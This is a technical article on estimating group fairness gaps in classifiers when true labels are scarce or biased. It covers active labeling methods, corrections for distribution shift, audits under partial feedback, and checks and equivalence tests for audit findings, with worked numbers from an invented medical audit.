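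Much of this gain may come from how the labels were split between groups, because the labels-only baseline drew cases at random. By the published counts, giving 58% of the labels to the younger patients would raise the effective sample size by a factor of 1.86 even without predictions. Ma and Candès acknowledge in their simulations that the measure inherently favors a method that adapts to unequal group sizes. A fairer baseline for an audit would use labels alone but split them well between the groups.

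The other tests cover less favorable conditions. In 932 breast cancer cases, the classifier missed many positives in the smaller group, Black women. OPAL still improved precision there, whereas labeling in proportion to uncertainty gave about the same precision as random labels alone. In protein data with more balanced groups, OPAL's advantage was smaller. With fewer than 500 labels in that data, its intervals sometimes covered the true value less often than the intended 90%.

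All of these tests concern how common an outcome is, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to estimate how often a classifier detects it. The theory covers smooth functions of several averages, including a TPR gap, which is built from p and h in each group. But with 229 labels drawn at random, group B would have about 46 positives, so the undercoverage seen with few labels could also affect confidence intervals for the gap.

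### Letting early labels guide later ones

An auditor who labels cases one at a time can use each result to choose the next case. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan et al., 2020) applies this idea to choosing groups. The auditor keeps a beta posterior for each group's accuracy, draws one value from each posterior, and uses the draws to calculate which group's next label should help most. The auditor then labels a random case from that group and updates its posterior. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a budget among options of unknown value. The labels within a group need no weights because its cases are chosen at random.

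The method chooses cases differently depending on the goal. When the goal is to estimate accuracy in every group, it selects more cases from larger groups, because the error it minimizes weights each group by its size. Using it this way to estimate the TPR in the invented audit would split the labels about 240 to 160. When the goal is to compare two groups, it chooses the case whose label should most increase confidence in the answer.

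Adaptive choice saved 5% to 35% of the labels needed to compare an image or text classifier's accuracy on two predicted classes. On photographs of house numbers, a comparison took 391 randomly chosen labels with flat priors and 205 with priors based on the classifier's scores. Adding adaptive choice to the score-based priors reduced this to 172, so most of the saving came from the priors. These counts also depend on a stopping rule that compared the answer with the fully labeled test set, which an auditor would not have.

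Choosing cases adaptively helps far more when the goal is to find the worst of many groups. Identifying the least accurate of 1,000 predicted classes in ImageNet required labeling 95% of the test set when cases were chosen at random, but 9% with Thompson sampling, an adaptive method. An auditor with dozens of combinations of race, age and sex could use the same method to find the group that needs a closer look.

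Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose individual cases instead. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how large the classifier's error on each unlabeled case will be. The method draws the next case with probability proportional to its predicted error, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Without the weights, the classifier looked clearly worse than it was. To reach the same precision as random sampling, the method needed about a quarter as many labels on two simpler image collections and about half as many on a harder one.

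The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. A classifier's own uncertainty can't reveal the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and in one test with little training data, choosing cases by that uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, which takes little compute and is a different type of model from the neural network being evaluated. This supports the earlier advice to look for misses with a model that uses different information. Kossen and colleagues also give every case a minimum labeling probability. Their method estimates averages such as accuracy over one population, so an auditor would have to run it in each group and add the TPR weights.

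### When queries are scarce instead of labels

Some research on "active fairness auditing" addresses a shortage of model queries rather than true labels. An outside auditor may have to ask a company for each of its model's decisions, or pay for each one. In the invented audit, the auditor already has all 10,000 scores and flags, so saving queries wouldn't help.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) started this line of work with the gap in selection rates between groups, which can be measured without true outcomes. Yan and Zhang assume the auditor knows how inputs are distributed in each group and which family of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers. Each output from the company's model rules out some models in the family. The auditor can stop once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap.

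This also protects against a company that changes its model after the audit. Suppose an auditor has queried a random half of the cases in a group. If the model family is flexible enough, the company can switch to a model that gives the same answers on those cases and different ones on all the others, which could change the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate would hold for every model in the family that gives the same answers on the queried cases.

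*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends this to several groups and reveals less about the model. Each query consists of one person from every group, and the company returns only the differences between its decisions on them. The average of these differences equals the difference between the groups' selection rates, however the auditor pairs people up. After 1,000 queries, the estimates were generally closer to the truth than those of methods that query individual cases. On the Florida rearrest data, this method and Yan and Zhang's both had errors below 0.01 percentage points, so the difference in accuracy has no practical importance.

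Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, audit language models for the gap in AUC between groups, assuming that true outcomes are known. AUC depends on those outcomes because it is the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. Their software fits two small models that both agree with the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most.

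In one test, researchers built a large bias into a model that classified toxic comments. The method took 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups. With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that inferred people's occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748, and the method was less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The 41-fold saving in the first test was in calls to a model, so the method would not reduce what an auditor has to pay a radiologist for true labels.

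| Method | Scarce thing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OPAL (Ma and Candès) | True labels | Comparisons of outcomes between groups |
| Active Bayesian assessment (Ji and colleagues) | True labels | Accuracy and similar measures by group |
| Active testing (Kossen and colleagues) | True labels | Average error in one population |
| Active fairness auditing (Yan and Zhang) | Queries to the model | Gap in selection rates |
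| Bias probes (Ajarra and Basu) | Queries to the model | Largest gap in selection rates among several groups |
| Audits of language models (Hartmann and colleagues) | Queries to the model | Gap in AUC |

### Reusing a design for another measure

A labeling plan that suits the TPR can be poor for other measures. Missed positives are among the unflagged cases, but false alarms are among the flagged ones, so the FPR calls for nearly the opposite plan. These are the standard errors, in points, from 80 labels in group B. The first row uses labels alone, and the others combine the labels with the known shares of flagged and unflagged cases:

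| Labels in group B | Standard error of the TPR | Standard error of the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 flagged, 72 unflagged (best for the TPR) | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| 40 flagged, 40 unflagged | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 72 flagged, 8 unflagged (best for the FPR) | 25 | 1.2 |

The plan that is best for estimating the FPR makes the TPR almost impossible to estimate. Similarly, a plan that is best for estimating the gap between groups makes the overall estimate less precise. With 171 labels in group A and 229 in group B, the variance of the estimated overall accuracy is about 50% higher than with a random draw of 400.

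Reusing labels makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every case had some chance of being labeled and the auditor recorded that chance. If some cases had no chance, as when a bank learns outcomes only for approved loans, weighting can't correct the estimate.

Researchers usually derive a separate rule for choosing cases for each measure they want to estimate. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, derives one for measures that average over pairs or larger sets of cases. Ma and Candès leave labeling plans for several comparisons at once to future work, and *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) calls dividing one budget across and within many related tasks an open problem. An auditor who has to report several measures can choose half of the cases with the rule for the most important measure and draw the other half at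 random.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Computing the gap after each batch of labels and stopping once the 95% interval excludes zero makes false alarms more likely. If there is no gap and the auditor checks five times, after equal-sized batches, at least one interval excludes zero about 14% of the time, rather than the 5% expected from a single check. Stopping this way also exaggerates real gaps. With 400 labels and the best split, the interval excludes zero only when the estimate exceeds 15 points, even though the true gap is 10.

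A vendor has the opposite temptation, to stop labeling early. With few labels, nearly every interval for the gap includes zero, so the vendor can report no significant gap.

An auditor can use early labels to choose later cases without causing bias, as long as they fix each case's labeling probability before seeing its label and use that probability in the weights. But the decision to stop labeling must not depend on whether the auditor likes the result.

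The simplest protection against the extra false alarms caused by repeated looks at the results is to fix the number of labels in advance, as OPAL does. An auditor who wants to look five times can use 99% intervals instead of 95% ones at each look. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% but makes the intervals 31% wider. With the betting test described earlier, an auditor can check a claim about one group's error rate any number of times.

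Hartmann and colleagues stop labeling when their interval is narrow enough, regardless of which values it contains. This is much safer than stopping based on the result, but with few labels the usual formula can produce an interval that is far too narrow, as shown earlier. The auditor should therefore also require a minimum number of labeled positives in each group before stopping.

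## Correcting for labeled cases that do not represent the population

Auditors often can't choose which cases to label, because the only labels come from another hospital, from last year or from loans that a bank approved. The auditor then needs an assumption, such as covariate shift or label shift, that links those labels to the cases being audited. Choosing a different assumption can more than halve the estimated gap between groups.

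### Two answers from the same data

Suppose the auditor has last year's labels for all 2,000 cases in group B, and the rates match those in the invented audit. The classifier flagged 20% of the cases, and 80% of the flagged cases and 5% of the unflagged cases were positive. This year's 2,000 cases have no labels, and the classifier flags 550 of them (27.5%), fewer than the 600 in the earlier example. The flag is again the only recorded feature.

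Under label shift, the TPR of 80% and the FPR of 5% carry over, and only the prevalence p changes. The flag rate is then

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.275,

which gives p = 0.225/0.75 = 0.30. The share of cases that are both flagged and positive is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, so the PPV is 0.24/0.275, or 87%.

Under covariate shift, the share of positives among flagged and unflagged cases carries over. The prevalence is then

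0.80 × 0.275 + 0.05 × 0.725 = 0.220 + 0.036 = 0.256,

and the TPR is 0.220/0.256, or 86%.

Both assumptions may be wrong. Suppose the hospital has a new scanner with grainier images, so the classifier wrongly flags 150 more healthy patients, and nothing else has changed. The classifier would also flag 550 cases.

| Group B this year | Label shift | Covariate shift | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
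| Prevalence | 30% | 25.6% | 20% |
| Flagged positives | 480 | 440 | 320 |
| Missed positives | 120 | 73 | 80 |
| TPR | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| FPR | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| PPV | 87% | 80% | 58% |
| TPR gap with an unchanged group A | 10 points | 4 points | 10 points |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses settings where the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time. It notes that most research on estimating performance has made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

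Subject knowledge can rule out some explanations for why the labeled cases differ from the population. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before, so covariate shift is the wrong assumption.

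The auditor can also settle the question by labeling a random sample of this year's flagged cases. About 30 labels give an 80% chance of distinguishing a PPV of 58% from one of 80%, while distinguishing 80% from 87% takes about 210.

### Importance weights for covariate shift

An auditor who accepts covariate shift can reweight the old labels to match the new mix of inputs. The importance weight of a labeled case is

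w(x) = share of pool cases with inputs x / share of labeled cases with inputs x.

The estimated TPR is the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives. In the example, each flagged case has a weight of 0.275/0.20 = 1.375, and each unflagged case has a weight of 0.725/0.80 = 0.906. The 320 flagged positives count as 440 and the 80 unflagged positives as about 73, which gives a TPR of 86% again.

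With many features, hardly any two cases have the same inputs, so the auditor can't find the weights by counting cases. The auditor can instead train a second model to tell pool cases from labeled ones. If the model gives a case a probability c of coming from the pool, the case's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). Alternatively, the auditor can divide the cases into a few kinds on which the classifier's error rates differ, and weight only by those.

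Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose half of the patients in group B's pool are over 60, but only 8 of the 80 labeled ones are. Each labeled patient over 60 then gets a weight of 5, and each younger one gets 0.56. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 80²/222, or about 29 labels.

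### Re-estimating prevalence under label shift

Lipton and colleagues start from a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. Months later, it suddenly flags 5% of patients. To find the new prevalence, they solve the flag-rate equation:

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With more than two outcomes, this becomes a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true outcome gets each prediction. The method requires that label shift holds, that there are labeled examples of every outcome that occurs in the pool, and that the equations have a unique solution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the solution is unique if TPR and FPR differ. The method works even if the classifier's scores are biased or uncalibrated.

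The weights now depend on the outcome instead of the inputs. In group B, each old positive counts as 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 cases and each old negative as 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The 320 flagged positives become 480 and the 80 false alarms become 70, so the PPV is 480/550, or 87%.

The TPR needs no correction, because all positives have the same weight. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that TPR and FPR gaps stay the same even if prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups, as long as label shift holds within each group. PPV and selection rates can still diverge between groups. In their simulations, the TPR and FPR gaps together stayed at about 3 points, while the gap in selection rates grew from near zero to over 20 points.

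A vendor may respond to such drift by choosing a new threshold for each group. When Asiaee and Aryan did this in a simulation, the gap in selection rates fell from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the TPR and FPR gaps together rose from 2.9 points to about 15. An auditor therefore has to recompute the TPRs from the old scores and labels whenever a vendor changes the thresholds.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names maximum likelihood as the other leading way to estimate the new prevalence. It uses scores and expectation-maximization. Given a current guess at the prevalence, the software converts each old score s into

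w₁s / (w₁s + w₀(1 − s)),

where w₁ and w₀ are the weights for positives and negatives under that guess. The average of the converted scores is the next guess. In group B, calibrated scores based on the flag alone would be 0.80 and 0.05. Starting from the old prevalence of 20%, the guesses are 25.6%, 28.2%, 29.3% and 29.7%, and they settle at 30%. The first of these is the covariate-shift answer, because the first pass uses the old scores unchanged.

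This method requires scores that are calibrated within each group. Asiaee and Aryan recommend it when the scores are calibrated, and the confusion matrix when the auditor doubts that they are. The two methods performed almost identically in their experiments.

Both methods are imprecise when there are few old labels. In the earlier sample of 80 cases from group B, the classifier flagged 13 of 16 positives and 3 of 64 negatives. The exact 95% intervals are 54% to 96% for the TPR and 1% to 13% for the FPR. With a flag rate of 27.5%, rates within these intervals are consistent with any prevalence from 17% to 50%.

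*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to many outcomes. They start with an interval for every entry in the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then find the smallest and largest weights consistent with all the intervals. They use these ranges of weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With only 100 labeled and 100 unlabeled cases, sets that treated the estimated weights as exact included the true outcome less than 90% of the time.

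Li, Han and Ma also tried the method on street images, with labeled images from Singapore and a pool from Boston. Label shift probably doesn't hold between the two cities, and the sets fell short of 90% even when they used the true share of each outcome. Sets based on the full range of weights reached 90%, partly because their extra width offset some of the error. That extra width shrinks as the samples grow.

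### Correcting each group separately

Suppose group A's flag rate is still 22%, while group B's has risen from 20% to 27.5%. Over both groups together, the rate has risen only from 21.6% to 23.1%, because four fifths of the cases are in group A. An auditor who computes one set of weights from these overall rates gets very different results from one who corrects each group separately:

| Estimate | Group A | Group B |
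|---|---|---|
| TPR under covariate shift, separate weights | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| TPR under covariate shift, shared weights | 90.8% | 81.3% |
| PPV under label shift, separate weights | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| PPV under label shift, shared weights | 83.4% | 81.7% |

Under covariate shift, the shared weights more than double the TPR gap, from 4 points to about 9. Under label shift, they reverse the PPV gap, putting group B almost 2 points behind when it is actually 5 points ahead. The shared calculation gives both groups a prevalence of 21.8%, although it is 20% in group A and 30% in group B. More labels wouldn't correct either error.

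### When the mix of cases within an outcome changes

The covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions both fail if the labeled sample differs from the population in both prevalence and the mix of mild and severe disease. Suppose two thirds of group B's positives have severe disease and one third have mild disease, and the classifier flags 90% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones. The TPR is 80%. If the labels come from a specialist clinic where 90% of positives are severe, the labels-only estimate is 87%, and a label-shift correction does not change it.

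De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed a model for this problem, called sub-class-conditional invariance. It treats each outcome as a mixture of subpopulations, or components. For the positives in group g, the density of the inputs x is

- in the pool: Σ w_gk φ_k(x)
- in the labeled sample: Σ v_gk φ_k(x)

Here φ_k is the normal distribution of the inputs in component k, which is the same in every group and in both samples. Only the proportions differ, with w_gk in the pool and v_gk in the labeled sample. The negatives have their own components and proportions, and each group has its own prevalence.

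The software fits the model by expectation-maximization and then reweights the labels:

1. Fit one mixture to the labeled positives and another to the labeled negatives. Assign each unlabeled case to the component with the nearest center.
2. For each labeled case, compute the probability that it belongs to each component of its own outcome. For each unlabeled case, compute the probability for the components of both outcomes.
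3. Update the shape of each component using all cases, the labeled sample's proportions using the labeled cases, and each group's proportions and prevalence in the pool using its unlabeled cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Weight each labeled positive by its density in the group's pool divided by its density in the labeled sample. The weighted average of the flags is the group's TPR. The labeled negatives give the FPR in the same way, and the PPV follows from TPR, FPR and prevalence.

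If the two forms of the disease are easy to tell apart, a severe case from the clinic gets a weight of 0.667/0.90 = 0.74 and a mild one gets 0.333/0.10 = 3.33. The corrected TPR is 0.90 × 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 3.33 × 0.60 = 0.80, which is the true value.

Step 5 can use either the group's own labeled cases or the labeled cases from all groups. Using all groups gives less noisy estimates for a small group, and it works even if the labeled cases have no recorded group.

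Like SSME, the method fits a mixture to labeled and unlabeled cases together, but it allows the labeled sample to have different proportions from the unlabeled one. It still needs labeled examples of every kind of case. In the earlier example of two worlds with the same inputs, the 160 additional missed positives look like negatives. If no labeled positive resembles them, the method will count them as negatives.

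### Tests on artificial data

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues generated artificial data sets of 25,000 cases, with 10% or 50% labeled, and varied how strongly the labeled cases differed from the pool. With the strongest selection bias, the average error in the uncorrected gap estimates reached 25 to 40 points. The corrected estimates became only slightly less accurate as the bias grew.

They also compared their method with Bayesian calibration, which does not correct for selection bias. Its errors grew with the bias, especially when half the cases had labels, because the biased labels then had more influence on the result. The version of the new method that uses all groups' labels was more accurate than Bayesian calibration in every setting. The version that uses only a group's own labels was slightly less accurate for TPR and FPR gaps when 10% of the cases had labels and the smaller group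 had only 5% of those labels (about 125).

These tests favored the new method because the data satisfied its assumptions exactly. Every data set was a mixture of normal distributions with shared components, and the software received the true number of components. The results show that the fitting works when the model is true, but not how often real selection bias takes this form. Even the smallest labeled samples had 2,500 cases, six times as many as in the invented audit.

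### The audit of MutPred2

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues then audited MutPred2, a program that predicts whether changing one amino acid in a protein causes disease. The labels came from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants found in patients, which overrepresents well-studied genes and frequently sequenced populations. The pool was 851,704 variants from gnomAD, a database of the general population. ClinVar often omits a patient's ancestry for privacy reasons, so the researchers could not have computed error rates by group from the labels alone.

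They compared variants found only in Europeans (excluding Finns) with variants found only in one of four other groups: African or African American, East Asian, Middle Eastern and South Asian. With three measures and three thresholds, this made 36 comparisons. All the gaps were about 2 points or less, and 15 were statistically significant. The largest for each measure were:

| Measure | Europeans | Comparison group | Gap, in points |
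|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 56.6% | 55.5% (African or African American) | 1.1 |
| FPR | 6.8% | 6.3% (African or African American) | 0.5 |
| PPV | 84.0% | 82.0% (Middle Eastern) | 2.0 |

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues report minimal evidence of unfairness, but their method could easily have missed a larger gap. It estimates every group's TPR from the same labeled variants and changes only their weights, so a gap can appear only if the groups have different mixes of components. With a single component per outcome, the estimated TPR would be the same for every group. If variants with similar features cause disease more often in one group than in another, the model may not detect the difference, much as one shared calibration curve missed most of the gap in the invented audit. Checking this would require labeled variants with known ancestry.

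The result also depends on gnomAD being the right target population. Doctors use such predictions for patients with a suspected genetic disease, whose variants may differ from those of the general population.

### Accuracy predictors and small groups

Software that predicts accuracy without new labels has improved, but there is little evidence on how well it works for each group. The system from Pham and colleagues predicts only overall accuracy, by comparing summaries of the model's behavior on its training data and on the unlabeled cases. They say that most earlier predictors apply to only one model, and users have to retrain or retune them for each new one.

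In the invented audit, one group's TPR can fall sharply while overall accuracy barely changes. If missed positives in group B double from 80 to 160 and flagged positives stay at 320, the group's TPR falls from 80% to 67%. Accuracy over all 10,000 cases falls only from 93.6% to 92.8%. An accuracy predictor that is typically off by 1 point couldn't reliably detect a 0.8-point drop.

An auditor could run a predictor on each group separately, but would then need evidence that it estimates the TPR accurately for groups of that size. Asiaee and Aryan estimate performance by group without new labels, but their guarantee requires label shift within each group. In their tests on the Adult census income data, they resampled cases to create this kind of shift.

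### Outcomes known only for approved cases

If a flag again means loan approval and a positive is someone who would repay, a bank can calculate the PPV from its past records but not the TPR, even with reweighting. For the TPR, it needs to know how many rejected applicants would repay, which it can learn only by lending to some of them.

Exploration can be expensive. In group B of the invented audit, lending to 72 randomly chosen rejected applicants would reduce the standard error of the TPR to about 8 points, but about 68 of them would default. In practice, many more rejected applicants might repay.

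Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, look for the cheapest way to explore. In their cost model, the auditor pays a small fee for each rejected applicant whose details they request, and a larger one if the bank lends to that person and the loan defaults. A repaid loan adds no cost, and the auditor can see each applicant's group for free. The auditor must decide whether the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps is at most a tolerated level γ or exceeds γ by more than a margin ε.

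Their first method, RS-Audit, uses

TPR = share of the group approved and repaying / share of the group who would repay.

The numerator comes from past records. For the denominator, the auditor takes new applicants from one group, has the bank lend to all of them, and stops once a fixed number τ have repaid. If this took N applicants, the estimated share who repay is τ/N. The auditor repeats the process for defaults to get the FPR, then does both for the other group.

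The auditor could instead take applicants from both groups as they come. With τ = 100, the auditor would then need about 2,500 applicants to find 100 in group B who repay, and about 1,900 of the 2,500 would be rejected applicants who default. Taking 500 applicants from each group would cause only about 760 such defaults, because the auditor would not collect more labels in group A than necessary, as in the earlier split of labels between groups. Das and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, no method can cause far fewer such defaults than RS-Audit.

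The theoretical guarantee is hard to use in practice. For two groups, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula sets τ at about 332,000, which would require about 1.7 million applicants from group B alone. In the experiments with real data, τ ranged from 5 to 1,000. On census income and law school data, with outcomes hidden to imitate lending, RS-Audit cost about half as much as the alternative.

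The second method, Exp-Audit, saves more by assuming that the features of repayers and defaulters in each group follow distributions of a known type, such as normal distributions, and that the two distributions are far enough apart. The software can then infer each full distribution from the part seen among approved applicants. A small number of exploratory loans gives a rough estimate of the share of applicants who would repay. The auditor then collects the features of many more applicants, but not their repayment outcomes, and the software guesses who would repay. As a result, the number of defaults no longer grows as the margin ε gets smaller.

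Exp-Audit cost much less than RS-Audit on both artificial data and census data, although its estimates on the census data were slightly less accurate. It still reached the right verdict in every test on the census data, which Das and colleagues had not adjusted to fit the assumptions. A bank's rejected applicants could differ from what the approved applicants' data would predict, for example because many have irregular incomes, so an auditor should compare the software's predictions with the outcomes of the exploratory loans.

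On artificial data with a margin of 25 points, Exp-Audit gave the wrong verdict in all five runs and RS-Audit in four of five. The true gap was above zero but below the margin, where neither method guarantees a correct verdict. An auditor should therefore choose γ and ε so that their sum is no larger than the smallest gap that matters.

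## Checking the estimate and reporting a finding

An auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from an estimate in several ways. Most of the checks take little work, but with 80 labels in a group they detect only large errors.

| Wrong conclusion | How it happens | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance: a real gap looks small | One model for both groups, a strong prior toward equality, or labels with the same blind spot as the classifier | True outcomes of unflagged cases, group by group |
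| False alarm: a gap appears where there is none | The auditor picks the largest of many gaps, or automatic labels are worse in one group | Joint bounds, and imputed against true outcomes in each group |
| Wrong sign: the report names the wrong group | Too few positives in the smaller group | An interval that includes zero |
| Interval too narrow | Small counts, or a biased estimate | Simulated coverage, and comparison with the labels-only estimate |

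The wrong sign is the easiest of these to guard against. In the invented audit, the labels-only gap has the wrong sign in one in six of all draws, but in only about one in 80 of those whose 95% interval excludes zero. As long as the estimate is unbiased, an auditor who names the worse-off group only when the interval excludes zero will rarely name the wrong one.

### Comparing with the labels-only estimate

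Any estimate that uses the pool should agree with the labels-only estimate, apart from chance. To test this, the auditor

1. computes both estimates from the same labels and subtracts one from the other,
2. resamples the labeled and unlabeled cases with replacement within each group, recomputes both estimates and records the difference, about 1,000 times, and
3. uses the standard deviation of the recorded differences as the standard error.

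A difference of more than two standard errors needs an explanation.

The resampling matters because both estimates use the same labels and so share much of their error. For group B's TPR, the standard error is 10.0 points with labels alone and 8.9 points with Infairness using the flag as the only predictor. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of only 4.5 points. An auditor who treated the estimates as independent would calculate 13.4 points for that standard error and overlook most problems.

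Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found the same mistake in audits of insurance prices. A standard test for whether a rating factor stands in for race compares the factor's coefficient in two regressions on the same prices. When the test treated the two coefficients as independent, it flagged none of 34 Illinois car insurers. With the corrected formula, the difference between the coefficients was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to matter for 16.

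In the earlier sample from group B with 20 flagged cases instead of 16, the labels-only TPR was 84% and the imputed TPR was 80%, a difference within one standard error. A difference of 9 points or more would suggest that the draw was not random or that the software has a bug.

The comparison is much less likely to detect bias in an estimate that hardly varies. The shared calibration curve put group B's TPR at 87% instead of 80%. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the check would detect this error in only one sample in ten. With 80 labels, the bias would have to be 28 points for the check to detect it four times in five. Detecting the 7-point bias equally often would take about 1,300 labels from group B.

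### Comparing imputed and true outcomes

This check tests the imputation directly on the cases that matter most for the TPR. The auditor splits the labeled cases into five parts and predicts the labels in each part using an imputation model fitted on the other four. Then, separately for flagged and unflagged cases in each group, the auditor adds up the predicted probabilities and compares the total with the number of actual positives.

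Checking the imputation model requires held-out labels, because predicted and actual totals match exactly on the cases used to fit Infairness's regression, even if the model is poor. The check also needs to treat flagged and unflagged cases separately, because the total can be right when the true positive rate (TPR) is wrong. For example, an imputation that finds 300 flagged and 100 missed positives in group B could have the correct total of 400 but an incorrect TPR of 75%.

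If the imputed positive rate among group B's unflagged cases is 5%, the auditor should expect about 3 positives among the 64 unflagged cases in a random sample of 80. If that rate is correct, seven or more would turn up only 4% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for doubting the imputation. The test on flagged cases is less sensitive because there are only 16 of them. If their imputed positive rate is 80%, nine or fewer positives should raise suspicion, but a true rate of 50% would produce a count that low in only about three samples out of four.

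### Labeling a fresh random sample

If the labeled cases were not drawn at random, every comparison among them is subject to selection bias. A new random sample from the pool avoids this bias, provided the auditor gets a label for nearly every case drawn.

The auditor decides in advance how many cases to check, draws them at random from the unflagged cases in one group, and has them labeled by people who don't see the score. The number of positives should be close to the sum of the imputed probabilities. With 80 fresh labels and an imputed rate of 5%, the auditor expects 4 positives and treats eight or more as an alarm.

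The table shows how often each check raises the alarm when the imputation implies 80 missed positives in group B:

| True number of missed positives | True TPR | 64 unflagged cases from a random sample of 80 | 80 fresh labels, all unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 4% (false alarms) | 5% (false alarms) |
| 160 | 67% | 46% | 55% |
| 240 | 57% | 86% | 93% |

Either check will usually catch a threefold undercount, but neither reliably catches a twofold one, which would still widen the gap with group A from 10 points to 23.

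An auditor can also use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that favor wordy answers when judging. They prove that an auditor can't use such a judge's comparisons to separate its bias toward wordiness from real quality, so a "debiased" ranking reflects the prior. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help, but testing the correction against 10 or more items of known quality did. No harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trial decisions, though those decisions weren't all independent and the true rate could be as high as 6%.

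### Measuring whether intervals are wide enough

Ji and colleagues measured coverage by hiding labels. They drew 1,000 small labeled samples from each fully labeled test set, computed an interval from each sample, and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from the full set.

An auditor with 80 labels in group B can't copy this. Hiding half of them leaves about 8 positives to serve as the truth, and a TPR based on 8 positives has a standard error of 14 points. The auditor can run the test on a group with many more labels, or simulate it:

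1. Assume the estimates are true, for example a TPR of 80% with 16 labeled positives.
2. Generate many artificial sets of labels from those values and compute the interval for each.
3. Count how many intervals contain 80%.

For these values, the auditor can calculate coverage exactly instead of simulating it. The interval from the usual formula contains the true TPR in only 85% of samples, while the interval from a flat prior contains it in 94.5%. The usual formula fails mainly when the classifier flags 15 or all 16 of the positives, which happens in 14% of samples and makes the interval much too narrow. The auditor should repeat the calculation for other plausible TPRs, since coverage changes with the TPR.

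Drawing samples without replacement from a small labeled set can make intervals look more reliable than they are. With 100 labels, Ji and colleagues' flat-prior intervals for the accuracy gap contained the gap measured on the full test set about 95% of the time on the census income data, but about 98% on the German credit data, where each sample included nearly a third of the test set. Drawing with replacement avoids this problem.

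A simulation can't show that a model is wrong if its labels are generated from that same model. Bayesian calibration can produce badly overconfident intervals, so the auditor has to test it on labels generated from a curve it can't fit exactly.

### How many missed positives would change the conclusion

The checks leave a range of possible errors, and a sensitivity analysis shows which of them would matter. In the invented audit, the number to vary is how many of group B's 1,600 unflagged cases are positive. With 320 flagged positives and group A's TPR held at 90%, the results are:

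| Missed positives in group B | Share of unflagged cases | TPR | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.3% | 90% | 0 points |
| 56 | 3.5% | 85% | 5 points |
| 80 | 5.0% | 80% | 10 points |
| 107 | 6.7% | 75% | 15 points |
| 137 | 8.6% | 70% | 20 points |
| 240 | 15.0% | 57% | 33 points |

An auditor who found equal TPRs would have counted about 36 missed positives. Counting just 21 more, or 1.3% of the unflagged cases, would put the gap above 5 points. If the auditor had instead found the true gap of 10 points, counting 24 fewer missed positives would reduce it to 5, and counting 27 more would raise it to 15.

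There are too few labels to measure differences this small reliably. If 3 of the 64 labeled unflagged cases are positive, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of positives runs from 1% to 13%, or between 16 and 209 missed positives. The gap could then be anywhere from 5 points in group B's favor to 30 points against it, even if we knew the true label of every flagged case.

### No gap found and shown to be fair

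A test may find no significant gap only because the auditor had few labels, and with enough labels even a trivial gap becomes significant. Huang and Hooker therefore recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two products work alike. The auditor sets a tolerance before seeing the data, and the classifier passes only if there is evidence that the gap is smaller than the tolerance.

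In practice, the auditor computes a 90% interval, which gives each end of the tolerance band its own 5% test. If the whole interval lies within the band, the verdict is a pass. If the whole interval lies outside, it is a fail. Anything else is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. With a tolerance of 5 points, the rule works like this:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict |
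|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −16 to +16 | Insufficient information |
| 10 | 10 | −6 to +26 | Insufficient information |
| 10 | 2.5 | +6 to +14 | Fail |
| 4 | 2 | +1 to +7 | Insufficient information |
| 3 | 1 | +1.4 to +4.6 | Pass |

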